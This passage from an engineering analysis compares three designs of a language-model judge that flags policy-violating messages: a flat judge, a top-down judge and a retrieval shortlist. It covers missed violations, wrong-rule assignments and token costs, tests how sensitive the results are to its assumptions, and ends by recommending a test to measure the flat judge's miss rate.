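- When the right rule is missing from the list, either because of a wrong group or a poor shortlist, the judge clears 60% of violations and flags the rest under a wrong rule.
- Each design wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, or 990. The top-down judge sends 5% of harmless messages to its second step, where it clears most of them.
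- Each rule or group description takes 300 tokens.

| Design | Missed violations | Wrong rule | Right rule | Judge calls | Policy tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat judge | 60 | 188 | 752 | 100,000 | 1.8 billion |
| Top-down judge | 102 | 106 | 792 | 105,890 | 0.2 billion |
| Shortlist | 94 | 124 | 782 | 100,000 | 0.3 billion |

The shortlist also needs 100,000 embedding searches, which cost little. The flat judge processes far more text, but its policy is the same in every call, and many providers charge less for repeated prompt text.

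The flat judge misses the fewest violations but assigns the wrong rule most often. The other two designs assign fewer wrong rules partly because they miss more violations, and a missed violation is never assigned a rule. Even so, both assign the right rule more often overall.

The flat judge's lead on missed violations depends on assuming that it clears only 6% of them despite reading 60 rules. If it cleared more than 9.4%, the shortlist would miss fewer, and above 10.2% the flat judge would miss the most of the three. The flat judge would lead on categories as well as missed violations if it named the wrong rule for less than 11% of the violations it flags, instead of 20%.

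Better retrieval could also change the result, since the shortlist would miss as few violations as the flat judge if it included the right rule 98.2% of the time. The 60% clearing rate for missing rules matters less. In the deletion test by Li and colleagues, models switched to "safe" in 36% to 82% of cases after the broken rule was removed. Across that range, the shortlist would miss between 75 and 112 violations, more than the flat judge's 60.

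The team could also combine two of the designs, using the full policy to decide what to flag and a shortlist to name the rule. If retrieval works equally well on flagged messages, and the judge picks the right rule as often as the shortlist judge does when it flags a violation, this design would miss 60 violations, name the wrong rule for 166 and name the right one for 774. It would need only 1,930 extra calls, one for each flagged message.

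False flags could outweigh all these differences. A design that wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages instead of 1% would flag 495 more of them, while the designs differ by at most 42 missed violations.

Before choosing, the team should measure how many violations the flat judge misses, since that rate determines how the options rank on missed violations. It can run each test violation through the judge twice, once with all 60 rules and once with only ten, including the rule that was violated. With 1,000 test violations, it would be able to estimate a miss rate of 6% to within about 1.5 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish it from 9.4%.
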